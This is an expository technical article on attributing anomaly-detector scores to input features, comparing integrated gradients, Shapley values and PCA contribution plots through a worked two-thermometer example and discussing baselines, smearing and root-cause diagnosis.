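# Feature Attribution for the Alarms of Anomaly Detectors

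## Anomaly scores and the methods that divide them among features

Anomaly detection finds observations that do not fit the pattern of the rest, such as a card payment unlike the customer's others or a change in a pump's vibration. Most detectors give each observation an anomaly score, a single number that is higher for more unusual observations, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An observation usually has many features (sensor readings, pixels, fields in an accounting record), and the score does not show which of them mattered. The 2025 survey *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* describes this as a practical obstacle in medicine, finance and industrial monitoring, because people are less likely to trust and adopt a detector when they cannot see why it flagged something.

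A feature attribution method takes the detector, the observation and its score, and returns one number per feature, meant to show how much that feature contributed to the score. The calculation is well defined, but it is less clear what the numbers mean for someone making a repair. A thermostat example from *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (Sipple, 2020) illustrates the problem. The device reports a room temperature and a setpoint, the temperature it is set to maintain. An anomaly can be a temperature far outside its usual range, or a temperature that has stopped following the setpoint even though both values look ordinary on their own.

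### From normal data to an alarm

*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) describes the usual procedure in two phases. First, an engineer fits a model to data recorded while the system was working normally. Then the model assigns a score $s(x)$ to each new observation $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and the monitoring software issues an alarm if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The procedure is attractive because it requires no examples of faults, which are rare, and the next fault may not resemble any earlier one. In practice, a few unnoticed anomalies in the training data do limited harm.

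Detectors differ in what they fit and therefore in what the score measures. If the model is a probability density $p$, the score is the negative log-likelihood:

$$s(x) = -\log p(x)$$

An observation's anomaly score can be the negative logarithm of its probability, so an observation ten times less probable than another scores higher by $\log 10$, about 2.3. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, call this the standard approach. For systems that predict one quantity $y$ from others, $x$, they use the variant $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is high when the measured $y$ is far from the prediction.

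The squared Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean $\mu$ of the normal data and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together:

$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several features, the inverse covariance matrix makes the score increase when an observation departs from the usual correlations between features, as well as when a value is extreme. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, the negative log-likelihood equals half this squared distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank observations identically.

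Reconstruction error comes from models that compress. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder $f$, which squeezes the input into a shorter code, and a decoder $g$, which tries to rebuild the input from that code. The score is the squared gap between the input and the rebuilt version:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the rebuilt value of feature $i$. A network that has practised only on normal data tends to rebuild unusual inputs badly. This score already comes as a sum with one term per feature, so it looks as if no attribution method is needed. Takeishi and Kawahara warn against reading the terms that way, because a healthy feature can show a large error when a correlated one is faulty.

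The remaining kind of score turns anomaly detection into classification. Sipple takes the observed data as one class and makes up the other, by drawing points uniformly at random from a box slightly larger than the observed range of every feature. A classifier $F$ then learns to tell real points (label 1) from random ones (label 0). Its output is high for normal observations, so the anomaly score is the complement:

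$$s(x) = 1 - F(x)$$

Some random points will land among the normal data and be mislabeled, but this is rare in high dimensions. If normal values occupied half the range of each of ten features, the normal region would fill less than a thousandth of the box. Unlike the other scores, this one has an upper limit, so a clearly anomalous point scores close to 1 and moving it further from the normal data barely changes its score.

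### Dividing the score

The gradient of the score at the observation shows how the score would respond to a tiny change in each feature, and it can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal if the score has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients (IG) to get round this. Their starting point is that when people blame something they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The method therefore needs a baseline $x'$, a comparison input that stands for the absence of whatever needs explaining. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the observation, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that feature travelled:

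$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the observation. Suppose the thermostat's detector uses the squared gap between reading and setpoint as its score. The baseline is an ordinary working morning with both at 21 °C, and the observation is a reading of 17 °C with the setpoint still at 21 °C. The score rises from 0 to 16. The setpoint did not change, so its attribution is zero. The gradient with respect to the reading is $-8\alpha$, which averages to $-4$ along the path. Multiplying this average by the reading's change of $-4$ degrees gives the reading an attribution of 16.

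The whole rise is accounted for, and this is no accident. IG satisfies completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = s(x) - s(x')$$

At each point on the line, the sum of gradient times distance over all features is the rate at which the score changes, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Completeness does not determine how the total is divided, since an attribution that gave all 16 points to the setpoint would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add other requirements. A feature that the function ignores must get zero, two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions, and two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values must get equal shares. They prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line always treats interchangeable features equally.

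Software rarely solves the integral exactly. It cuts the line into $m$ steps and takes a sum:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the thermostat, 20 steps give 16.8 instead of 16, an error of 5%, and 300 steps give about 16.05. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% on their networks. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in score. A strongly curved function needs more steps. For a translation system they used up to 1,000, and Sipple used 2,000 to explain a neural-network detector.

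A single baseline can leave blind spots. If the baseline is a black image, then a pixel that is black in the observation has travelled no distance, and IG gives it nothing however much it mattered. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which is IG averaged over many baselines drawn from a dataset $D$:

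$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The formula can be estimated by drawing a random baseline and a random position on the line, computing one gradient, and averaging over many such draws. The attributions now add up to the observation's score minus the average score in $D$. For a detector, the natural choice of $D$ is its normal training data. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes this averaging for counting every baseline equally, whatever the input. The explanation of a thermostat alarm at midnight, for example, would draw as heavily on noon readings as on night ones. *FRInGe* (2026) reports a more general point from earlier work, that different baselines encode different ideas of what it means for a feature to be missing.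 Rules for choosing a baseline for sensor data are covered in the discussion of faulty building and aircraft equipment.

The Shapley value approaches the same division from game theory, where it shares out a joint gain among players. With features as players, start with all of them absent, bring them in one at a time, and record how much the score jumps when feature $i$ arrives. The jump depends on which features came before, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

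$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n - |A| - 1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\Big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $v(A)$ is the score when only the features in $A$ are present, and the fraction in front is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of $A$ come before $i$. The values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. This property is called efficiency here and is the same as completeness. The formula doesn't specify what "absent" means, and few detectors accept inputs with missing values. Two common solutions are to replace an absent feature with a fixed reference value or to average the score over values from the data. The Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly because twenty features have over a million subsets. Tools such as SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based methods, therefore generally estimate them from a sample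 of subsets.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example in which the two approaches disagree. The function is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the baseline at zero and the observation at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. It could represent a detector whose score rises only as far as the weaker of two warning signs. Along the straight line from the baseline to the observation, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so IG assigns it the entire change of 1. In the Shapley calculation, the function changes only when the second input is added, so averaging over the two orders gives each input one half. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, which seems right, since both follow from reasonable definitions.

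Shapley values and expected gradients differ less for smoother scores. Idé and Abe, who call the latter expected integrated gradients, prove that the two methods agree up to the second order of a Taylor expansion when absent features take values from the same data that supply the baselines. The methods therefore give identical results for a squared Mahalanobis distance, which has no higher-order terms, but may differ for a neural network with sharp bends.

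LIME, the other common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the observation, scores them, and fits a linear model to the scores, whose coefficients serve as the attribution.

### What changes when the output is an anomaly score

These methods were all developed outside anomaly detection. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated IG on networks that recognise objects, grade eye disease, classify questions, translate text and screen molecules. Erion and colleagues wanted attributions they could use while training predictive models. A review by Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (2023), found that research on explanation had dealt mainly with classification and regression and had only recently turned to anomaly detection. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2022) reports that much of the work on model-agnostic methods was designed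 for image classification. The imported methods have nevertheless become baselines for newer ones. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) introduces a detector designed to be explainable and compares its explanations with those of SHAP, LIME and other methods on 47 datasets. The paper reports that the built-in explanations were more accurate and needed far fewer queries to the detector.

The baseline causes the most trouble when attribution methods for classifiers are applied to anomaly detectors. For an image classifier, a black image is a natural baseline because it contains no objects and scores near zero for every class. For an anomaly detector, the baseline should contain nothing abnormal, but a black image or a row of zero readings is usually highly abnormal. Sipple concludes that the baseline must be an observation that the detector scores as normal. Such a baseline also gives technicians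 expected values to compare with the observed ones, such as an expected 21 °C against an observed 17 °C.

The same problem affects any method that removes features by substituting other values for them. Tritscher and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of wire mesh in which one wire is bent. Replacing the whole defect with average pixel values leaves a smudge on the mesh, which may get as high an anomaly score as the bent wire. The score then doesn't drop, and the method misses the defective pixels. In a photograph of a dog, by contrast, the same substitution does remove the dog.

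Idé and Abe raise a more basic objection for detectors that compare a prediction $f(x)$ with a measurement $y$. They prove that IG, expected gradients, Shapley values and LIME give the inputs the same attributions for the deviation $f(x) - y$ as for the prediction alone, because $y$ enters only as a constant, whose gradient is zero. If a model predicts that a building will use 100 kWh, the attributions are the same whether the meter shows 100 or 300 kWh. Idé and Abe conclude that these methods do not explain anomalies.

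The proof supports that conclusion only for the signed difference between prediction and measurement. Squaring the deviation, as a Gaussian log-likelihood does, multiplies the gradient by $2(f(x) - y)$, so the attribution depends on the measurement again. The result is therefore a good reason to attribute the anomaly score itself rather than the underlying prediction. The paper's other criticism, that all these methods except LIME depend on a baseline or a whole data distribution, still applies after this change.

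### Three questions behind one alarm

Someone who receives an attribution may want to know which features raised the detector's score, which readings are abnormal, or what went wrong in the system. These questions are easy to confuse. The first is about how the detector computes its score, and an attribution that reports this correctly is faithful. The second depends on the data and on what the readings should have been. The third is about people and equipment, such as valves and wires, and its answer is the root cause.

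Papers draw these distinctions differently. Takeishi and Kawahara distinguish attributing a score to features from anomaly localisation, which is identifying the features that are actually anomalous. They argue that rigorous localisation requires a physical or causal model of the system, and that attribution serves as a partial clue because such a model is often unavailable. In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Sipple and Youssef (2022) distinguish symptoms from diagnosis. The algorithm's explanation covers only the symptoms, and a human expert has to combine them with knowledge of the equipment to find the cause.

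In the thermostat example, the reading is 17 °C and the setpoint is 21 °C. IG attributes the entire score to the reading if the baseline is a working morning with both values at 21 °C, and to the setpoint if the baseline is a normal night with both at 17 °C. Both attributions are faithful because the detector computes only the squared difference between the two values, which is the same whichever one changed.

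Neither reading is abnormal on its own. The building sits at 17 °C every night and has a setpoint of 21 °C every working day, so only the combination is unusual. To call the temperature the abnormal reading, someone has to add information that the detector did not receive, that it is ten in the morning and the room should be warm.

Several causes could produce the same two numbers. The temperature sensor may have failed while the room is comfortable, or a heating valve may have stuck, in which case both numbers are accurate. Somebody may have wedged a window open, or the heating schedule may have started an hour late with nothing broken. These causes call for different repairs or none, but for a given baseline they all produce the same score and attribution. A better attribution method could not distinguish them, because the input does not contain the necessary information.

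Sipple observes that when an anomaly in climate-control equipment is attributed to a single feature, the cause is usually a broken sensor, while attribution to several features helps to identify a mechanical fault such as a defective valve or a stuck damper. This rule of thumb comes from people who know the machines, and it works only for causes that leave a trace in some measured quantity. A window, for example, has no sensor.

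The distinction also matters for judging the methods. If an attribution names the wrong sensor for a known fault, either the method misdescribed the detector, or it correctly described a detector that was responding to the wrong thing. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an empirical test that distinguished errors of the method from errors of the model, or either of them from artefacts of altering the data. Axioms constrain how a method describes the detector, but they don't guarantee that the attribution identifies the real fault. Tritscher and colleagues instead tested explanations only on detectors that perform well, so that fewer mismatches would come from the detector. Good performance did not fully solve the problem, and they did not use one set of accurate image detectors because earlier analysis had shown that the models relied on spurious correlations.

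## A worked example with two correlated sensors

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same water tank. Their readings rise and fall together, but not perfectly, because each has some noise of its own and the water is not equally warm everywhere. After rescaling, each sensor's normal readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between the two sensors is 0.9. A reading of 3 is therefore three standard deviations above average. Now suppose sensor 1 shows 3 and sensor 2 shows 0.

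### The score of the reading (3, 0)

The squared Mahalanobis distance needs the covariance matrix and its inverse:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.19 is $1 - 0.9^2$. Because the mean is zero, the score works out as

$$s(x) = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}$$

For (3, 0), only the first term is nonzero, so the score is $9/0.19 = 47.4$. *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) describes a common cutoff, the value that 97.5% of normal Gaussian readings fall below. For two features the cutoff is 7.4, so the score is far above it and triggers the alarm. The score is this high because sensor 2 is at its average while sensor 1 is not; if both sensors had read 3, it would have been only 9.5.

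Writing the same score in terms of the sum and the difference of the readings makes this easier to see:

$$s(x) = \frac{(x_1 + x_2)^2}{3.8} + \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{0.2}$$

The first part measures how warm or cold the tank is overall, and the second measures how far the thermometers' readings differ. For (3, 0), the two parts are 2.4 and 45. Nearly all of the alarm therefore comes from the difference between the readings, which is attributable equally to both sensors.

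### Three baselines and three verdicts

The gradient of the score at a point $x$ is $2\Sigma^{-1}x$. On the straight line from the mean to the observation, the gradient grows in proportion to the distance travelled, so its average is half its final value, $\Sigma^{-1}x$. IG multiplies this average by each feature's change and therefore gives feature $i$ the amount

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, 0) = x_i\,(\Sigma^{-1}x)_i$$

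For (3, 0), $\Sigma^{-1}x$ is (15.8, −14.2), and the attributions are (47.4, 0). Sensor 2's attribution is zero because its reading equals the baseline, even though the score is very sensitive to it. For any other baseline $x'$, the same reasoning gives sensor $i$ an attribution of $(x_i - x_i')\,(\Sigma^{-1}(x + x'))_i$.

Baselines other than the mean are also reasonable. If sensor 1 is right, the best guess for sensor 2 is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which suggests (3, 2.7) as the baseline. Someone who doesn't know which sensor is right might choose (1.5, 1.5), the point closest to the observation where the two readings are equal.

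| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the mean | 0 | 47.4 | 0 |
| (3, 2.7), sensor 2 as sensor 1 predicts it | 9.0 | 0 | 38.4 |
| (1.5, 1.5), the nearest agreement | 2.4 | 24.9 | 20.1 |

Completeness holds in every row, and all rows use the same detector and observation. Yet the alarm is attributed to sensor 1, to sensor 2, or almost equally to both, depending on the row.

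The mean is not a neutral baseline in this table, because it equals the observation with sensor 1 corrected. If sensor 2's reading of 0 is correct, the best guess for sensor 1 is 0.9 × 0 = 0, which gives (0, 0). Each of the first two baselines changes only one sensor, so IG assigns the whole change in score to that sensor.

Requiring the baseline itself to look normal, as Sipple does, rules out absurd comparisons but can still leave more than one baseline to choose from. The requirement would exclude (3, 2.7) at the 7.4 cutoff, because its score is 9, but not at a 99% cutoff, which would be 9.2. A slightly milder reading of (2, 0) scores 21.1, which is still a clear alarm. The baselines (0, 0) and (2, 1.8) are both normal, with scores of 0 and 4, but they produce attributions of (21.1, 0) and (0, 17.1) respectively. The discussion of faulty building and aircraft equipment covers more specific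 rules for choosing a baseline.

The path matters as well as its starting point. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that IG implicitly assumes the features are independent along its straight line. In the tank, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 0) raises one thermometer's reading while the other stays at its mean, which would not happen in normal water. Suppose the path instead went from (0, 0) to (3, 2.7), with both readings rising together, and then to (3, 0), with only sensor 2's reading falling. The first leg would give 9 points to sensor 1 and none to sensor 2, and the second leg would give 38.4 points to sensor 2. So even with the mean as baseline, sensor 2's share can be 0 or 38.4 points, depending on the path.

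The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no feature attribution is free of assumptions and that people should report the assumptions with the result. For this alarm, the report would have to include the baseline and the path, because together they determine which thermometer a technician removes first.

### A high sensor or a stuck one

At least two faults produce the reading (3, 0). In the first, the water is at its average temperature, sensor 2 reports it correctly, and sensor 1 has drifted upwards. In the second, the water is hot, sensor 1 reports it correctly, and sensor 2 has stuck at its average value. The detector receives the same two numbers in both cases, so neither the score nor its attribution can be used to determine which fault occurred.

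The readings give some evidence against the second explanation, because it requires an unusual temperature as well as a fault. In normal data, sensor 1 is three or more standard deviations from its mean only about once in 370 readings. Under the Gaussian model, a true value near 3 is about 90 times rarer than one near 0. The 9 points left over at the baseline (3, 2.7) measure this rarity.

An engineer may know something that outweighs that factor. If sensor 2's model is known to stick often, or if somebody turned on the heater an hour ago, the second explanation may well be the better one. The covariance matrix describes only how the sensors behave when they work, not how often each one fails. Earlier readings would also help, since a stuck thermometer usually shows a flat line, but a score computed from a single moment doesn't use them.

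### Negative blame

Now suppose sensor 2 reads 2 instead of 0, while sensor 1 still reads 3. The score falls to 11.6, which still triggers an alarm. IG from the mean attributes 18.9 to sensor 1 and −7.4 to sensor 2.

The Shapley value, with an absent sensor set to its mean, gives the same two numbers. If sensor 2 is added first, the reading goes from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and the score rises by 21.1. If it is added second, the reading goes from (3, 0) to (3, 2) and the score falls from 47.4 to 11.6, a change of −35.8. The average of the two changes is −7.4. It is negative because sensor 2's value of 2 makes sensor 1's value of 3 much more plausible, and this effect outweighs the value being somewhat odd on its own.

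Sensor 2's attribution of −7.4 does not show that the sensor is working properly. When sensor 1 reads 3, sensor 2 should read about 2.7, and its shortfall of 0.7 is about 1.6 times the usual scatter around that prediction. If the baseline is (3, 2.7) instead of the mean, sensor 2's attribution becomes +2.6 and sensor 1's becomes zero, although the reading is the same. With the mean as the baseline and sensor 1 at 3, sensor 2 gets a negative attribution for any value between 0 and 2.7. A thermometer that reads far too low can therefore appear to reduce the alarm score because it moved in the direction the correlation predicts.

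### The closed form and its corrections

The agreement between IG and the Shapley value at (3, 2) is no coincidence. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser proved that for any number of features, with absent ones set to their means, the Shapley values of the squared Mahalanobis distance are

$$\phi(x) = (x - \mu) \circ \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. This is the IG formula from the mean. When a feature arrives, the score changes by a term of its own plus twice a cross term for each feature already present. Any other feature comes earlier in half of the possible orders, so on average the factor of two disappears, and what remains is the formula.

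Unlike most Shapley values, these need almost no extra computation, because computing the distance already produces the individual products. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) restates the result and extends it to observations that form a table. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends the idea to whole curves, for which the attribution also shows when the unusual behaviour occurred.

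Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also derive a score for each pair of features. For features $i$ and $k$, it is twice the product of their deviations and the matching entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The score is high for a pair like (1.5, −1.5), where each value is ordinary but the combination is strange. With the mean as reference, however, the score is zero for the reading (3, 0) because sensor 2's deviation is zero, even though the alarm is almost entirely due to a broken relation between the two sensors.

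Fast computation doesn't make the mean a better reference point. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser offer two iterative procedures that go beyond a single attribution. The first, the Shapley Cell Detector, moves the value of the feature with the largest attribution towards the mean. It then recomputes the attributions and repeats, adding features as needed, until the score drops below the cutoff, and flags the features it had to move as suspects.

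The second procedure, the Multivariate Outlier Explainer, replaces the mean with a reference point that depends on the observation. It first predicts every feature from all the others. Then it moves the most suspicious features towards their predictions and recalculates the reference point from the remaining features. For the tank reading (3, 0), the first reference point is (0, 2.7), because the procedure predicts each sensor from the other. The first attributions are 85.7 for sensor 1 and 76.7 for sensor 2, which are much closer together than 47.4 and 0. They add up to far more than the alarm's own score because (0, 2.7) is also very abnormal. With only two sensors, there is no reliable majority, so the procedure has little information for improving the reference point.

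With more than two sensors, a majority can agree, but two procedures can still flag different sensors. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give an example with five features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. The observation (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5) has a score of 44.9, against a 99% cutoff of 15.1. The plain Shapley values are 0, −5.1, 9.9, 15.3 and 24.8, and the first procedure moves the last three features to their means. The second procedure instead flags the first two, with a reference value of about 2.2 for each. Either the last three readings are too high or the first two are too low, and the paper points out that nothing in the example settles which.

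In simulations, where the altered values are known, the second procedure did better when some features were strongly correlated. For the hardest anomalies, in which each value looked normal on its own but the combination did not, 92% of the features it flagged had been altered, compared with 55% for the first procedure. Both procedures found about 55% of the altered features. When correlations were low, the first procedure was slightly better at balancing finding altered features against flagging unaltered ones. A reference point built from the other features therefore helps most when those features are good predictors, and enough of them must be unaffected by the anomaly.

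In a dataset of cars, both procedures flag price as the main reason that two very expensive sports cars, a Bugatti Veyron and a Pagani Huayra, stand out. The procedure with the second reference point also gives a large share of the attribution to the Pagani's weight. The Pagani weighs 1,350 kg, compared with the Bugatti's 1,990 kg, and is unexpectedly light for its price.

### Smearing in industrial monitoring

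Chemical engineers ran into these problems well before machine learning researchers took up attribution. Their standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, keeps the first few, and rebuilds each observation from those alone. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, as with an autoencoder.

For the two thermometers, PCA's first direction is the diagonal, along which both rise together, and it accounts for 95% of the variance. With that one component, PCA rebuilds (3, 0) as (1.5, 1.5), the third baseline in the table. The gaps are 1.5 and −1.5, so each sensor's squared error is 2.25. For any reading $(x_1, x_2)$, both squared errors equal $(x_1 - x_2)^2/4$, so a bar chart of this detector's errors would show two equal bars whichever thermometer had failed.

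Engineers call such a bar chart a contribution plot. It became popular because it requires no examples of past faults. Westerhuis and colleagues reported in 2000 that a faulty variable raises the bars of healthy ones, an effect known as smearing. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) traced this effect to the compression itself, because reducing many variables to a few components and expanding them again mixes faulty and healthy values. The paper found smearing in all three general contribution formulas it examined. The extent of the smearing depended on how many components the engineer had kept, and it tended to grow with the correlation between variables.

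One of the three, partial decomposition, is the IG formula with the mean as the baseline when applied to the Mahalanobis distance. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues call its negative values counterintuitive. Another, complete decomposition, multiplies the observation by the square root of the inverse covariance matrix and squares each entry, so no contribution is negative. For (3, 0) the contributions are 34.0 and 13.4, so sensor 2 receives over a quarter of the total even though its reading is exactly average.

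The effect also occurs with real measurements. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, took a dataset of car specifications and replaced one value at a time with an extreme one. In one trial, the replaced value was a car's weight, but its engine size had the largest reconstruction error. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) still uses reconstruction errors this way, plotting each variable's contribution to an autoencoder's error in a simulated chemical plant. For a fault in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, the bar for the variable matching the fault stood well above the others. This shows that the plot can identify the right variable, but one match doesn't show how often the largest bar would belong to a related variable instead.

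Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed the third of the general formulas as a remedy. A sensor's reconstruction-based contribution is the largest fall in the score from adjusting that sensor alone. In the tank, the best adjustment of sensor 1 is to 0, which lowers the Mahalanobis score by 47.4, and the best adjustment of sensor 2 is to 2.7, which lowers it by 38.4. These are the attributions from the first two baselines. They no longer add up to the score, but together they show that correcting either sensor would explain most of the alarm, which neither row of the table shows alone.

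Alcala and Qin acknowledge that smearing remains. When sensor 1 alone is off, sensor 2's contribution is the square of the correlation times sensor 1's, or 81% of it in the tank. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be 25%. The method guarantees that the faulty sensor's contribution is at least as large as any other, provided that only one sensor is faulty and every other one reads exactly its mean. A single fault much larger than normal variation comes close to meeting these conditions. The older squared errors lack this guarantee. If the compression discards only one direction, they rank the sensors by their weight in that direction, regardless of which one failed.

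But the guarantee permits ties. For the PCA error of (3, 0), the reconstruction-based contributions are 4.5 each, because changing either thermometer's reading to match the other removes the error. The contributions tie with any number of sensors when the compression discards a single direction. The condition also fails in the stuck thermometer example, where the healthy sensor reads 3, the faulty one reads its mean, and the healthy sensor gets the larger contribution.

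The remedy improves diagnosis when its assumptions roughly hold. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults of random size in a process with six sensors. Among the faults that the reconstruction error detected, the squared errors identified the faulty sensor 78.3% of the time and the new contributions 90.9%. Combining the reconstruction error with a distance inside the retained components raised these figures to 95.3% and 97.9%.

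Van den Kerkhof and colleagues, also using six simulated sensors, compared three contribution formulas with the much cruder rule of suspecting the sensors furthest from their own means. For small single faults, reconstruction-based contributions to the PCA error beat the crude rule, and for large ones both reached 100% accuracy. With two simultaneous faults, the crude rule was better overall than all three formulas, and complete decomposition of the PCA error was never right more than 7% of the time. They advise detecting faults with all the variables together and then looking for the faulty sensor one variable at a time, unless the principal components have a clear physical meaning.

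That advice assumes that real faults resemble the simulated ones, which were offsets added to ordinary readings and so tended to push the faulty sensor away from its mean. A thermometer stuck at its average reading stays at its mean, so the crude rule would pick sensor 1 in both stories about the tank.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues make an exception when the components have a physical meaning, and recommend reporting which component is abnormal instead of which sensor. This suits the tank better. The tank's two components are the overall temperature and the disagreement between the thermometers, and the disagreement accounts for 45 of the 47.4 points. A message that the thermometers disagree by three units would be correct whichever one had failed, and the technician could then lower a third thermometer into the water.

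## Shapley values for reconstruction errors and other anomaly scores

The Shapley calculations for the water tank replaced an absent sensor's reading with its mean. This is one possible rule for computing $v(A)$, the score when only the features in the subset $A$ are known. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* describes the Shapley value as the only division of the squared Mahalanobis distance with certain fairness properties. This division is unique only for a given rule, and a different rule leads to a different division.

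### Three rules for a missing feature

Baseline replacement fills the gaps with values from a fixed baseline $r$. Writing $x_A$ for the known features and $r_{A^c}$ for the baseline values of the others, the score is

$$v(A) = s(x_A, r_{A^c})$$

Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, does this with several baselines from a background dataset and averages the results.

Conditional averaging asks what the missing readings would probably have been, given the known ones, and averages the score over those possibilities:

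$$v(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(X) \mid X_A = x_A\big]$$

Takeishi and Kawahara proposed a rule specifically for anomaly scores, which gives the missing features whatever nearby values make the score lowest:

$$v(A) = \min_{y \text{ near } x,\; y_A = x_A} s(y)$$

The result measures how abnormal the known readings are when the others take the available values that give the lowest anomaly score. An ordinary classifier has no equivalent, because neither a high nor a low output means there is nothing to explain, as a low anomaly score always does.

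For the reading (3, 0), with no limit on how far the minimising rule may move a value, the three rules give these scores and attributions:

| Rule | Neither sensor known | Only sensor 1 | Only sensor 2 | Both | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at the mean | 0 | 47.4 | 0 | 47.4 | (47.4, 0) |
| Conditional average | 2 | 10 | 1 | 47.4 | (27.2, 18.2) |
| Lowest score | 0 | 9 | 0 | 47.4 | (28.2, 19.2) |

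Each attribution again averages a sensor's contribution over the two orders of arrival. Under the minimising rule, the score stays at 0 when sensor 2 arrives first, because sensor 1 can also be 0. When sensor 2 arrives second, sensor 1 is already fixed at 3, and the value of sensor 2 that minimises the score is 2.7. Replacing 2.7 with the true value of 0 raises the score from 9 to 47.4, an increase of 38.4. Sensor 2's attribution is the average of 0 and 38.4, which is 19.2.

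With the mean as baseline, sensor 2 gets no attribution, as before. The other two rules use the correlation to predict 2.7 for sensor 2, so its actual reading looks wrong. In effect, the minimising rule averages the two explanations of the tank's readings. In the first, sensor 1 has drifted and accounts for all 47.4 points. In the second, sensor 2 has stuck and accounts for 38.4 points, and the remaining 9 go to sensor 1 for its unusual temperature reading. The rule weights the two equally, although normal data make the second much less likely.

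Conditional averaging gives each sensor one point less than the minimising rule. Sensor 2 scatters around its prediction even when it behaves normally, and this scatter adds 1 to the average score. The same holds for any number of features if the data are Gaussian and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Every missing feature then adds 1, so the two rules rank the features identically. The rankings can differ for other detectors.

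The minimising rule also removes the negative attribution at the reading (3, 2), giving 8.3 and 3.3 where baseline replacement gave 18.9 and −7.4. Fixing another feature leaves fewer values free to adjust, so the lowest achievable score cannot fall. In its exact form, the rule therefore never produces a negative attribution.

### Computing the lowest score

The exact rule is hard to use, since someone would have to decide what counts as "near" for every observation. Takeishi and Kawahara replace the limit with a penalty. With the features in $A$ held at their observed values, their algorithm looks for a local minimum of

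$$s(y) + \frac{\gamma}{|A^c|}\sum_{i \notin A} \frac{(y_i - x_i)^2}{x_i^2}$$

where $|A^c|$ is the number of missing features and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used $\gamma = 0.01$ and found that results hardly changed between 0.001 and 0.1. The search follows the gradient of the score, so the detector must have one.

The penalty divides by the observed value, so it is undefined for sensor 2's reading of 0. If sensor 2 read 0.01 instead, the penalty would let it move only to about 0.14, far short of 2.7. So when an engineer has rescaled the data to mean zero, a thermometer stuck near its average is the hardest one to move. Dividing by each feature's normal variance would avoid this.

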